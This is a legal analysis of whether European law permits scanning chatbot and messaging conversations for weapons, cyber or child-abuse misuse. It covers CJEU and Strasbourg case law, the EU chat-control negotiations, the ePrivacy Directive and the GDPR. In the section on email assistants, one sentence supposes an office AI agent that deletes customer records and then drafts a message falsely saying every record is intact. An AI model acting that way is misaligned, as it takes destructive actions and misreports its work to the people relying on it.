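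The Court's first reason rests on a word in one directive, so it does not establish a ban on AI in mass screening. It also does not fit most classifiers, whose internal settings stay the same until engineers train and release a new version. If people test and approve each version, the provider can say that no criterion changed without human review.

Opacity is harder to get around, because any EU scanning law must respect the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. A person must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves at that stage, but the court that hears the case must be able to examine them. A watchlist match is simple to explain, but a classifier's score of 0.93 for a conversation comes with no reason, and if a second model writes one, it may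 not describe what produced the score. A government would do best to treat the score only as a reason for a human to look, and to base any later decision entirely on grounds that the reviewer can state. Whether that would satisfy the Court is uncertain, since the score would still determine which conversations people review.

### Content and the essence of a right

A limitation must also leave the essence, or core, of a right intact. A measure that damages the essence is unlawful however important its aim, so the court does not go on to weigh that aim against the harm to the right. This may be the most serious obstacle in European law to scanning conversations to prevent a catastrophe.

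The Court of Justice has seldom found that a measure compromised the essence of a fundamental right. It did so in *Schrems* (2015), in which the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems objected to Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. As *Making the essence of fundamental rights real* records, the Court held that a law giving public authorities access "on a generalised basis" to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court had found the essence intact because the Data Retention Directive did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications.

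Access to the content of calls comes closer to the core of the right to privacy than access to metadata does. From metadata, an official can learn that a woman spent twenty minutes on the phone to a cancer clinic, and can probably guess why, but cannot learn what she told the doctor. If the state has access to the content of all calls, nobody can keep what they say on a call from it. However, the Court recognised that metadata, taken as a whole, can also reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships very precisely.

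Prompts and answers are content. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court found that the essence of the rights to privacy and data protection was intact, partly because airline booking data concern only certain aspects of a person's life. Conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, however, can concern any aspect of a person's life.

A defender of scanning would reply that *Schrems* concerned public authorities with access to everything. If the provider's software scans the conversations, discards nearly all of them immediately and passes on only a few confirmed cases, the authorities never have general access to the content. This argument is credible, but the Court has not ruled on it. It is strongest for matching fingerprints of known files, where the software checks only whether a file is on a list. A classifier that detects attack planning has to process the meaning of every conversation,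 which seems much closer to reading them.

### The Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to accept the interception of content. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the British agency GCHQ was tapping the cables that carry internet traffic. Journalists and campaign groups sued, and in 2021 the Grand Chamber held in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention and that states have wide discretion to decide whether they need it for national security.

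The judges divided interception into initial collection, automated searching with chosen terms, examination by analysts, and later storage and use. The interference grows more serious at each stage, and safeguards must cover all of them. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent supervisors must be able to review it while it runs and afterwards. The British system failed because a minister authorised the warrants, because the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and because terms tied to a particular person needed no prior internal approval.

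For AI, this would mean that an independent body approves the kinds of conversation the scan will look for and separately considers any search aimed at a named user. Governments should be careful about relying on this precedent, because the Court was dealing with foreign intelligence collected mostly from international traffic. Scanning everything a country's residents ask a chatbot is domestic surveillance, for which *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is a better guide.

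Russian law required messaging services to keep the content of all communications for six months and records of them for a year, to give the security services direct access, and to supply whatever was needed to decrypt the messages. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour.

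End-to-end encryption lets only the communicating parties read a message, and the judges accepted that weakening it would affect people who posed no threat. They also found that the law impaired the very essence of the right to private life, in so far as it gave the authorities generalised access to content without sufficient safeguards. The qualification about safeguards suggests that the Strasbourg court might accept general access to content if the safeguards were good enough. The Luxembourg judges added no such qualification in *Schrems*, so a scanning law could be compatible with the Convention and still breach the Charter.

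### The fight over scanning for child abuse

The closest Europe has come to testing AI scanning of content is a dispute over private messages. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation to combat child sexual abuse, which would have allowed a court or independent authority to issue a detection order requiring a messaging or hosting service to search its users' communications. Orders could cover known abuse images, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them. Services can match known images against a list, but they have to infer grooming from the course of a conversation, much as a chatbot provider would have to infer that a user was planning an attack.

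The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, asked its own lawyers for advice. Their *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023), dated 26 April, applied the case law on privacy and data protection to the orders. EDRi's *Council poised to endorse mass surveillance as official position for CSA Regulation* quotes the lawyers as seeing "a serious risk" that the orders would compromise the essence of both rights, and as warning of "general and indiscriminate access to the content of personal communications" by companies. The lawyers treated access by companies acting under an order as the problem, which answers the defence that only a company's software reads the messages.

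The lawyers also compared the orders with *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court allowed automated analysis of everyone's metadata only to meet a threat to national security. Content is more sensitive than metadata, and child abuse, however grave, is serious crime rather than a threat to national security. The lawyers thought an order would be lawful only if it were confined to people with at least an indirect link to such abuse.

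The Commission's staff defended the proposal in a paper that the Council of the European Union circulated the following month. They argued that the scheme as a whole was not indiscriminate, because a national court would issue an order only after carefully assessing the particular service. This is a good answer to the objection that the law would cover every service. It is a weaker one once a court has made an order against a service with a hundred million users, none of whom has to be a suspect. Agence Europe's *European Commission cannot conclude “with absolute certainty” that detection orders are compatible* reported that the same paper acknowledged uncertainty about the Charter.

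Outside lawyers mostly sided with the Legal Service. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, an academic study, concluded from the case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential communications affects the essence of the rights concerned. In *Legal opinion* (2023), Christopher Vajda, a former judge of the Court of Justice, found the orders difficult to reconcile with the Charter, though his work was commissioned by a member of the European Parliament who opposed them. The Legal Service's opinion is better evidence because the Council's lawyers were giving their own client unwelcome advice, but no court has ruled on the question.

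*CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes how the Council dropped mandatory detection orders. Denmark tried to revive them during its Council presidency in 2025, but met opposition from Germany and others and gave up in the autumn. On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted a position without them. It would require services to assess and reduce their risks, and would make permanent the temporary law that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. The EU has since extended that temporary law to 2028.

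Detection is still the main obstacle in the negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, says the dispute is between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the sixth round of talks, at the end of September, brought no agreement on private chats. The negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wants searches limited to known images and specific users, with prior approval. Ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December 2026, and the next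 round is set for 8 December.

In Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, defended the Parliament's position by saying that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. Politicians on both sides have reasons to overstate their legal case. But after four years of argument about one of the most widely condemned crimes, neither the Council nor the Parliament supports compulsory scanning of everyone's messages. A government that proposed compulsory scanning of everyone's chatbot conversations would need a stronger justification than crime, most obviously the prevention of catastrophe.

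### Does the prospect of catastrophe change the answer?

#### National security

The Court of Justice ranks the aims that surveillance may serve. Crime in general justifies only minor interferences. Serious crime and serious threats to public security can justify grave ones if they are targeted. National security ranks highest and is the only aim for which the Court has allowed general retention of traffic and location data or automated analysis of every user's metadata.

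Governments cannot get around the ranking by calling a serious crime a threat to national security. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU describes national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, or directly threaten society, the population or the state. It distinguishes such threats from the "general and permanent risk" that people will commit serious crimes. Graham Dwyer, who was convicted of murder in Ireland partly on the evidence of his telephone records, challenged the law under which companies had kept them. In its ruling on that case earlier in 2022, the Court refused to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security.

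An AI-assisted release of a dangerous pathogen would plainly meet the description. But the state would have to prove, on sufficiently solid grounds, that the threat was "genuine and present or foreseeable". General forecasts about AI would probably not be enough, but intelligence about a group seeking such a weapon might be, particularly if tests showed that a model available to the group could give it real help.

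Even then, the measure has to be temporary. The state can extend it if the threat persists, but a court or an independent body whose decisions bind the government must be able to check both the threat and the safeguards. A temporary measure is a poor fit for a danger that comes from the spread of knowledge, because the knowledge does not go away. National practice has been more accommodating. In 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the terrorist threat justified general retention of metadata as long as the government reassessed it regularly, and the government then renewed the order year after year. A scanning law for AI could become permanent through the same kind of repeated renewal.

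Two uncertainties remain. First, the national-security exception has so far covered only metadata, and if scanning content damages the essence of the right to privacy, national security cannot justify it. Second, EU law applies to these measures because the state imposes duties on companies. If an intelligence agency intercepted the traffic without a provider's help, national law and the Convention would apply instead, and judges would start from the more permissive reasoning in *Big Brother Watch*.

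#### The duty to protect life

States also have a legal duty to protect people from one another. In the 1980s a London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police knew of several worrying incidents but did not arrest Paget-Lewis in time, and in 1988 he shot Ahmet and his father, killing the father. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) the Strasbourg court held that the authorities violate the right to life if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost on that point because the police had too little evidence of such a risk.

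*Osman* strongly supports acting on a credible warning but gives little support for searching everyone's conversations for warnings. The court said that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and that the police must respect other Convention rights, including privacy, when they carry it out. A reviewer who finds a plan to kill a named person is in much the same position as an officer in *Osman*, whereas someone who proposes to scan every chatbot user has not yet identified a victim or a suspect.

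Another line of cases covers dangers to unnamed people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The court held that a state must regulate dangerous activities and act on known risks. A government that had firm evidence that an AI model could guide amateurs to a biological weapon, and did nothing, could face a similar complaint. But it could choose among several responses, such as requiring testing before release, restricting the model's riskiest abilities or controlling the necessary materials. Each of these options weakens the case that it had to read everyone's conversations.

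#### Bostrom's argument

The most far-reaching case for surveillance comes from a philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than caution, and that this luck may run out.

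In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Among millions of people with the means, a few would want to destroy a city, out of hatred or madness, or for ransom. Threats of punishment would not stop those willing to die. The state would have to intervene before they acted, and since anyone might be preparing an attack at home, it would have to be able to see what everyone was doing. Bostrom suggests that each person might wear a device with cameras and microphones, with software analysing the recordings and officers looking at whatever it finds suspicious.

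He claims that if a technology of this kind arrives, and nobody can keep it out of people's hands or remove the motive to use it, then extremely effective preventive policing may be the only way to survive. He does not recommend building such a system now. He acknowledges that it could entrench a tyranny, and suggests designs that require several independent parties to agree before anyone sees the data.

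Scanning chatbot conversations looks modest compared with this, and its supporters can make a stronger case than Bostrom's general argument. An AI model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would come close to what Bostrom calls a black ball. The preparation becomes visible in the conversation with the model, and the company running the model is supplying the help. EU law already requires shops to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be used in explosives, so it is hard to see why a company that supplies instructions should have no duty to notice when a user is preparing a weapon.

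The best legal reply to Bostrom is that European law does not let a large enough harm outweigh everything else. He multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss, which makes almost any intrusion worthwhile. Judges weigh the size of the harm when they assess proportionality, but only after finding that the essence of the right is intact, and they require evidence of an actual threat. The drawback is that a court might demand proof that becomes available only when it is too late. The rule exists because governments have often claimed that a danger was exceptional, and judges have no reliable way to test claims about inventions that do not yet exist.

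The practical objections concern whether scanning would work. Someone planning mass murder can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where no provider sees the conversation. To prevent this, the state would have to monitor the computers themselves, which leads back towards Bostrom's wearable cameras. This objection is weaker on suitability, because the CJEU held in *Digital Rights Ireland* that ways around a measure limit its usefulness but do not make it unsuitable. It is stronger on necessity, because alternatives such as screening synthetic DNA orders catch an attacker whichever model he used, without reading anyone's private thoughts. Attacks are also so rare that most people flagged by even an accurate scanner would be innocent.

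A credible and specific danger would therefore strengthen a government's case considerably, but it would probably justify only a temporary scan directed at that danger. The EU Court of Justice would most likely reject a permanent law that required providers to read every conversation and was justified by what AI might one day make possible, while the European Court of Human Rights is harder to predict.

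### What a scanning law would have to contain

No court has approved compulsory scanning of everyone's content on any terms. If the essence of the right to privacy does not rule it out altogether, the judgments suggest that a law ordering AI providers to scan would have to meet at least these conditions:

1. The statute defines what the scan looks for, whom it covers and what may happen after a flag. It can leave room for technical change, but not for the government to add new purposes.
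2. A scan of all users serves national security. A scan to fight serious crime covers only people whom objective evidence links to it.
3. The government shows a genuine and present or foreseeable threat. The order expires unless the threat persists, and a court or an independent body can end it.
4. An independent body approves the categories of search in advance. Less intrusive measures, such as restricting a model's abilities, would not be enough.
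5. People test and approve the criteria and every change to them, and check regularly for errors and discrimination.
6. A trained human reviews each flag before anyone acts on it, and the person affected can learn enough to challenge the result in court.
7. Authorities receive only material that supports a reasonable suspicion. The provider does not keep unflagged conversations for the state's purposes.
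8. Nobody has to weaken end-to-end encryption for all users.

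## Does the secrecy of communications cover a conversation with a machine?

The judgments on bulk surveillance limit what a state may order. The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, protects the secrecy of communications and also restricts the companies that carry them, even when no government has asked those companies to look at the messages. If the directive covers conversations with chatbots, a provider needs the users' consent or a specific law before it scans those conversations for misuse. The directive probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot, but it probably does apply when other people join.

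### What the directive forbids

Article 5(1) requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from tapping, storing or otherwise monitoring communications and the related traffic data "without the consent of the users concerned". Companies may store a message for as long as they need to deliver it, and Article 15(1) lets member states make further exceptions by law, for example to investigate crime. Under Article 6, companies must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need them for transmission, though they may keep them for a few other uses, such as billing.

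General data protection law sometimes lets a company process personal data for good reasons of its own, but Article 5(1) contains no such option. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati (2026) point out in *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance* that a company that carries messages has to comply with both laws, so a lawful basis under the GDPR does not excuse it from the directive.

*The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, 2019) traces the secrecy of communications to early postal services, which guaranteed it mainly so that merchants would trust them with trade news. Rulers later took over the post and routinely read the mail, and in the nineteenth century most European constitutions responded with a right to secret correspondence. The paper finds that the right now serves privacy, freedom of expression and trust in the companies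 that carry messages. Trust matters because senders have to hand their messages to these companies and can't control what the companies do with them.

When a customer writes to a bank, the postman must not open the letter, but the bank's clerk has to. A chatbot provider seems closer to the bank than to the postman, because its model answers the user's message.

### A person alone with a chatbot

The ePrivacy Directive applies to "electronic communications services". Until 21 December 2020, that term covered mainly services that conveyed signals, such as telephone networks, and left out most messaging apps. The European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) replaced the definition with one that depends more on what a service does for its users. Since that date, the directive has also applied to "interpersonal communications services", which include messaging apps, web-based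 email and internet calls.

The *European Electronic Communications Code* defines an interpersonal communications service as one that enables "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information" over electronic networks "between a finite number of persons", who decide who receives it. A chatbot is interactive, but it is hard to call it interpersonal. According to the Code's preamble, these services cover only communications between natural persons (human beings), not exchanges between machines. The preamble does not mention exchanges between a human and a machine, but a conversation with only one human in it is not between "persons" in any ordinary sense.

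The Code also excludes services that provide the content sent over a network or exercise editorial control over it. This exclusion probably applies to chatbots, because the provider generates one side of the conversation.

A lawyer arguing that chatbots fall within the definition could cite another sentence in the preamble, under which communications involving a company can count if a natural person takes part on at least one side. On this argument, someone who asks ChatGPT a question is communicating with OpenAI. But the same reasoning would make a bank's online application form a communications service, and the preamble expressly excludes websites. It would also make OpenAI the recipient of the message, and people don't usually say that a recipient who reads a message has intercepted it.

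An argument from the law's purpose is more promising. The Code's legislators wanted people to have equal protection when they switch to services that are "functionally equivalent" to older ones. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* observes that hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots as though the conversation were private, and a court might decide that these conversations deserve the same secrecy as letters. But the legislators were thinking of apps that replace telephone calls, texts and emails to other people. Someone who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage is using it in place of a diary or a counsellor, and the Code does not regulate those.

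No EU court appears to have decided whether the secrecy of communications covers conversations with a chatbot, but the wording of the law favours the providers. American investigators may take a different view. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre, infers from an agent's affidavit that the US government treats prompts and replies as the contents of communications. If European courts do exclude chatbots, data protection law still protects users against the company, and the Charter still protects them against the state.

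### When other people join in

Suppose four friends plan a holiday in an app where they share one conversation with an AI model, and one of them tells the others about her cancer treatment. The Code's preamble lists group chats among interpersonal services, and the four friends are still writing to one another when a model is added. The provider would therefore probably need the consent of all four before it scanned their messages for misuse.

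The provider might reply that the group function is only a "minor ancillary feature" of a chatbot, which the Code exempts. Under the preamble, courts should interpret that exemption narrowly and from the user's point of view. A feature is minor if it is of very little use to people and they barely use it. To be exempt, it must also be technically impossible to use without the main service. Chat inside an online game might qualify, depending on how it works. A group function that a company advertises and many people use almost certainly would not.

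The provider could ask everyone to consent when they join, but that consent must meet the standard of data protection law, which requires that people be free to refuse. A scan that users can refuse will miss many of those it is meant to catch. The provider could more easily defend scanning only the messages that people address to the model, since they have chosen it as a recipient. This argument works if the model responds only when someone prompts it, but it is much weaker if the model processes the whole conversation.

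#### Assistants with access to email

The directive clearly covers email. A user who lets an assistant read her inbox and draft replies has consented, but the people who write to her have not, and Article 5(1) refers to the consent of the "users concerned" in the plural. However, anyone who receives a letter may show it to a secretary, and an assistant from an unrelated company that gets the emails from their recipient is in much the same position.

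The comparison holds best if secrecy ends once a message has arrived. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen treat whether it does as a separate question about the scope of the right. If it does, the assistant's provider can scan the emails as far as data protection law permits. If secrecy continues, the scan might need the agreement of everyone who has ever written to the user.

A company that runs both the mailbox and the assistant has a weaker case, because it also carries the mail. It could not use the assistant to search customers' mail for weapons plans and then claim it was only helping them with their correspondence. Checking the emails the assistant writes is easier to justify. If an office agent deletes customer records and then drafts a message saying that every record is intact, its provider can stop the draft before it becomes a communication.

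#### AI inside messaging apps

Messaging apps can offer a model that summarises conversations between people, or one that users can message as a contact. The model has to process everyone's messages to summarise a conversation. If one participant asks for the summary, the others may have a complaint under Article 5(1), particularly if the company then uses the text for its own purposes.

The Code requires an exchange between "persons", but the ePrivacy Directive defines a communication as information exchanged between "a finite number of parties" over a covered service. Secrecy might therefore cover a message to a bot that appears as a contact in a messaging app, even though it would not cover the same message typed into the bot's own website. The app company would have to keep the message confidential, while the bot's operator could read it as the recipient. A company that runs both the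 app and the bot would have to show that it read the message only as the recipient.

The United Kingdom keeps similar rules in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The law firm Bird & Bird warns that those rules can apply when communications companies use communications data to provide or improve AI features.

### Scanning on the user's own device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies to any company, so a chatbot provider must comply with it even if Article 5(1) does not cover its service. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. Consent is not needed if the sole purpose of the access is to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

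The rule behind cookie banners also covers connected cars, televisions and smart glasses, as well as instructions that make a device send information elsewhere, as Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati explain. It would probably cover a chatbot app that checked prompts on the phone and sent the company a flag. The provider could argue that the check is part of the service, but the user asked for an answer, which the model can produce without the check.

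Article 5(3) is much less of an obstacle if the app sends the prompt to the company's servers and the company scans it there, because the user chose to send the text. This gives providers a perverse incentive to collect every message, since scanning on the phone is more likely to need consent, even though it could let the company see only the flagged messages.

The rule also matters for agents that work on a user's computer. A coding agent told to repair a program has to open the program's files, and the exception for requested services should cover that. The exception would not obviously cover opening other folders to check whether the user is writing malware.

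These rules may soon change. The Commission proposed a new ePrivacy Regulation in 2017 but withdrew it in 2025 after years of deadlock, so the 2002 directive still applies. The Commission now wants to move the rules on access to personal data on devices into the GDPR, keeping consent as the general rule but with wider exceptions. Some companies want to go further and rely on their own legitimate interests, which could include security. If they succeed, scanning on the device will become much easier to justify.

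### The exception for child abuse

The search for child abuse material provides the best evidence of what happens when voluntary scanning needs an exception. Before December 2020, messaging and webmail companies that scanned for this material had to comply only with the GDPR. The new definition then brought them under the ePrivacy Directive, so complying with the GDPR was no longer enough, although the scanning had not changed.

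The EU responded with Regulation 2021/1232, adopted in July 2021. It conditionally suspended Articles 5(1) and 6(1) for companies that voluntarily searched for abuse images and grooming. The companies still needed a lawful basis under the GDPR. The regulation was meant to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law, but the talks dragged on and legislators extended it to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years.

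#### The law lapses

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament agreed to an extension, by 458 votes to 103, but only until August 2027 and on much narrower terms. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* sets out the main ones:

- Companies could search generally only for images already identified as abuse material.
- They could look for new images or grooming only after a specific report, for example from a user or a competent authority, and only as far as that report required.
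- They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages.
- They could process the content of messages but not the traffic data.

The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Child sexual abuse online*, adds that the measures should target people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspects of a connection to child sexual abuse material. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat who steered the text through Parliament, said narrowing the scope would produce a law able to "withstand judicial scrutiny".

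The member states wanted the Commission's proposal unchanged. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), the talks reached an impasse on 16 March because members of Parliament insisted on changing the scope. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, as the European Parliament announced. The regulation expired after 3 April.

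Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap responded with a joint statement, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (Microsoft, 2026), which called the lapse an "irresponsible failure" and promised to "continue to take voluntary action" on their interpersonal communications services. News outlets took this to mean that the companies would keep scanning, though the statement does not detail what each company did. Manaud, in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*, reports that the Commission refused to comment on whether this was legal. It did say that protecting children should not depend on companies' "autonomous business decisions".

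Without an exception, scanning private messages was very probably unlawful unless users had consented or national law allowed it. The companies had argued much the same. In February, DOT Europe, which represents large online services, had used its *Open letter to the negotiators of the extension of the interim derogation* (2026) to warn of "a legal vacuum". The companies' promise to continue scanning shows that a legal ban may achieve little when the authorities are reluctant to enforce it, but not that a court would have found the scanning lawful.

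#### The law returns

The member states sent the proposal back to Parliament for a second reading. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection. That would have been enough at a first reading, but at a second reading rejection needs an absolute majority of all members, which the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) put at 360. Members who stayed away therefore in effect helped the proposal to pass. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) counts more than 100 absentees at the last session before the summer holidays.

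Other amendments received more votes for than against but also fell short of 360. One would have limited scanning to specific suspects (322 to 255), another would have banned searches for new images (345 to 237), and a third would have banned searches for grooming (346 to 254). Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states accepted that change on 23 July, with only Hungary voting against, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). France agreed but complained that the exclusion was too broad.

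The European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows scanning for the "sole purpose" of finding, reporting and removing child abuse material and detecting grooming. The new law has applied since 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available and consult the data protection authority before they use it, although those already scanning have a few months to comply. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out the substance of what people say.

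#### For and against the scanning

Supporters point to the children investigators find through these reports. The EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, says in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that up to 99 per cent of reports come from voluntary searches. Experts cited in JBizNews' *‘Irresponsible failure’* recorded a 58 per cent drop in reports during the earlier legal gap in 2021. A coalition of 247 children's organisations called the 2026 lapse a "deeply alarming and irresponsible gap in child protection". The problem also appears to be growing. According to Commission figures in CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, reports of newly created material rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold.

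The figures support the claim that scanning produces most of the reports, but they are a poor measure of how many children scanning protects. The number of reports can rise because companies search harder, and several reports may concern the same image. The EPP Group also claims that up to 55,000 reports a day went missing after April because the platforms could no longer scan. That claim is hard to reconcile with the promise by four of the largest companies to continue scanning.

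Opponents object that the companies search the private messages of people nobody suspects. EDRi warns that the temporary law could make a disproportionate practice seem normal. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati add that people use these services to talk to lawyers, doctors and journalists. They also argue that it becomes harder to tell private surveillance from state surveillance when companies search for crimes that governments want them to act on. The EU legislators partly agree, accepting in the new regulation's preamble that even voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users and that victims themselves need confidential ways to seek help.

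The narrower terms that Parliament proposed in March would answer much of this objection, since matching known images reveals nothing about the rest of a conversation. They would also leave most grooming undetected, because children often don't realise they are being groomed and so don't report it. This is the strongest argument for broad scanning, but such scanning requires software to examine ordinary conversations between adults and children, most of which involve relatives, teachers or friends.

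### Scanning for weapons and cyber misuse

No similar exception covers weapons or cyber attacks. The new regulation permits scanning only for child abuse, and its preamble confirms that the ePrivacy Directive still governs everything else companies do with messages. A messaging company that runs a grooming detector could not legally add a category for bomb-making, even if the change were technically easy.

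The EU also could not simply copy the child abuse exception. Software has to understand questions to detect dangerous ones, and the regulation forbids software that can understand text. A copied exception would work for finding known files but not new plans.

The directive already gives companies some room to monitor communications. Article 4 requires them to protect the security of their own services, which helps to justify blocking malware that threatens the network. It would be a weak basis for looking for customers who plan to attack somebody else. A member state could pass its own law under Article 15(1), but the limits on bulk surveillance would apply to that law.

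A political campaign for a new exception would be hard to win. Supporters of scanning for child abuse could point to children whom investigators had rescued, yet twice in four months more members of Parliament voted against the exception for such scanning than for it. Supporters of scanning for biological weapons would have to rely on the scale of a disaster that has not happened.

Providers of ordinary chatbots probably need no exception. Oddly, a company would then be allowed to scan a person's questions to its model about nerve agents, but a messaging app's operator would not be allowed to scan a conversation between two people on the same subject.

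The chatbot company's freedom to scan messages depends on a legal definition, as the messaging companies' freedom did until December 2020. A court could read the definition more broadly, or the legislature could rewrite it, and scanning that is now lawful would then need consent or an exception. A provider can reduce that risk by separating messages between people from messages to the model and scanning only the latter.

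## What may a provider scan and keep under EU data protection law?

A chatbot that falls outside the ePrivacy Directive still comes under the GDPR, which covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. The GDPR probably allows a provider to scan prompts for weapons misuse on its own initiative and keep the findings for a limited time. Keeping conversations for years, banning people automatically and sharing lists of banned users are much harder to justify.

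Suppose a provider runs a classifier over every prompt in its consumer app to find people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. A pharmacology student in Lyon asks how nerve agents stop people breathing, and mentions in the same conversation that she takes medication for epilepsy. The classifier flags her question. No EU court has ruled on such a scan, so lawyers have to work out her rights from the GDPR and judgments about social networks, search engines and credit scores.

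In this example the provider is the controller, because it decides why and how to use her data. When a business buys access and its staff write the prompts, the provider mostly works on that business's instructions. But it probably becomes a controller for any scan it runs for its own safety purposes.

### The legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent would not work, because a person planning an attack would refuse it. Contract covers the processing needed to answer the user's question, but the model can answer without a weapons check. Legal obligation does not apply, because no EU law requires the provider to scan. The most realistic basis is the provider's legitimate interests. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists contract as the basis for responding to users and legitimate interests as the basis for detecting abuse and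 protecting the public.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, also prefers legitimate interests. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted for public consultation, describe this as the most suitable basis for companies that search voluntarily for illegal content. The guidelines cover intermediaries under the Digital Services Act, so they may apply to an ordinary chatbot conversation only by analogy. Courts do not have to follow them, though national regulators usually do.

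A provider can rely on this basis only if its interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

The Board regards protecting users from illegal content as clearly legitimate, particularly where the content can reach the public. The student's question reaches nobody else and is legal to ask. The provider would therefore do better to claim an interest in stopping people from using its product in an attack than an interest in helping the police. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. The Board adds that the Digital Services Act gives hosting companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify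 possible offences.

To show necessity, the provider must show that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. The student could argue that the provider should instead train its model to refuse dangerous questions. The provider can answer that a refusal stops one request but doesn't stop a person from rewording it until the model answers. That is a good argument for scanning prompts as they arrive, but the provider needs further reasons to store them.

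The balancing part depends heavily on what users reasonably expect and on whether children are among them. The provider must tell people which interest it is pursuing and what it does to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* says that the company prevents misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Such a warning helps, but it hardly proves that users expect a stranger to read what they write about a health condition such as epilepsy. The gravity of a chemical attack weighs in the provider's favour, so a scan for weapons that could kill thousands would be easier to defend than a scan for every breach of the terms of use.

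Under Article 21, the student can object to any processing based on legitimate interests, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It has such grounds for the scan itself, because attackers would otherwise opt out. The provider will find it much harder to justify keeping her conversation once a reviewer has decided that her question was innocent.

### How much data, and for how long?

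Under data minimisation, a provider may process only the data necessary for the scan. The Board wants companies to detect illegal content without any personal data where possible. A classifier can score a prompt without data about who wrote it, but it would then miss attacks spread over several conversations. To connect them, a provider needs an account identifier and some record of the earlier prompts, but not the user's contacts or precise location. The Board applies the same limit to training, so a provider cannot train its classifier on all its old conversations merely because it has them.

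The GDPR also forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than their purpose requires, but it sets no maximum number of days. The most useful judgment is *Schrems v Meta* (2024), in which Max Schrems complained about Facebook's use of his data for advertising, including advertisements aimed at gay people. The Court of Justice held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, without any time limit or distinction between types of data.

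A provider that kept every conversation indefinitely, in case a better classifier later found something in it, would face the same objection. A court might accept longer retention periods for preventing a chemical attack than for selling advertisements, because the purpose is more important. It would probably still expect an end date, and shorter periods for conversations that nobody has flagged.

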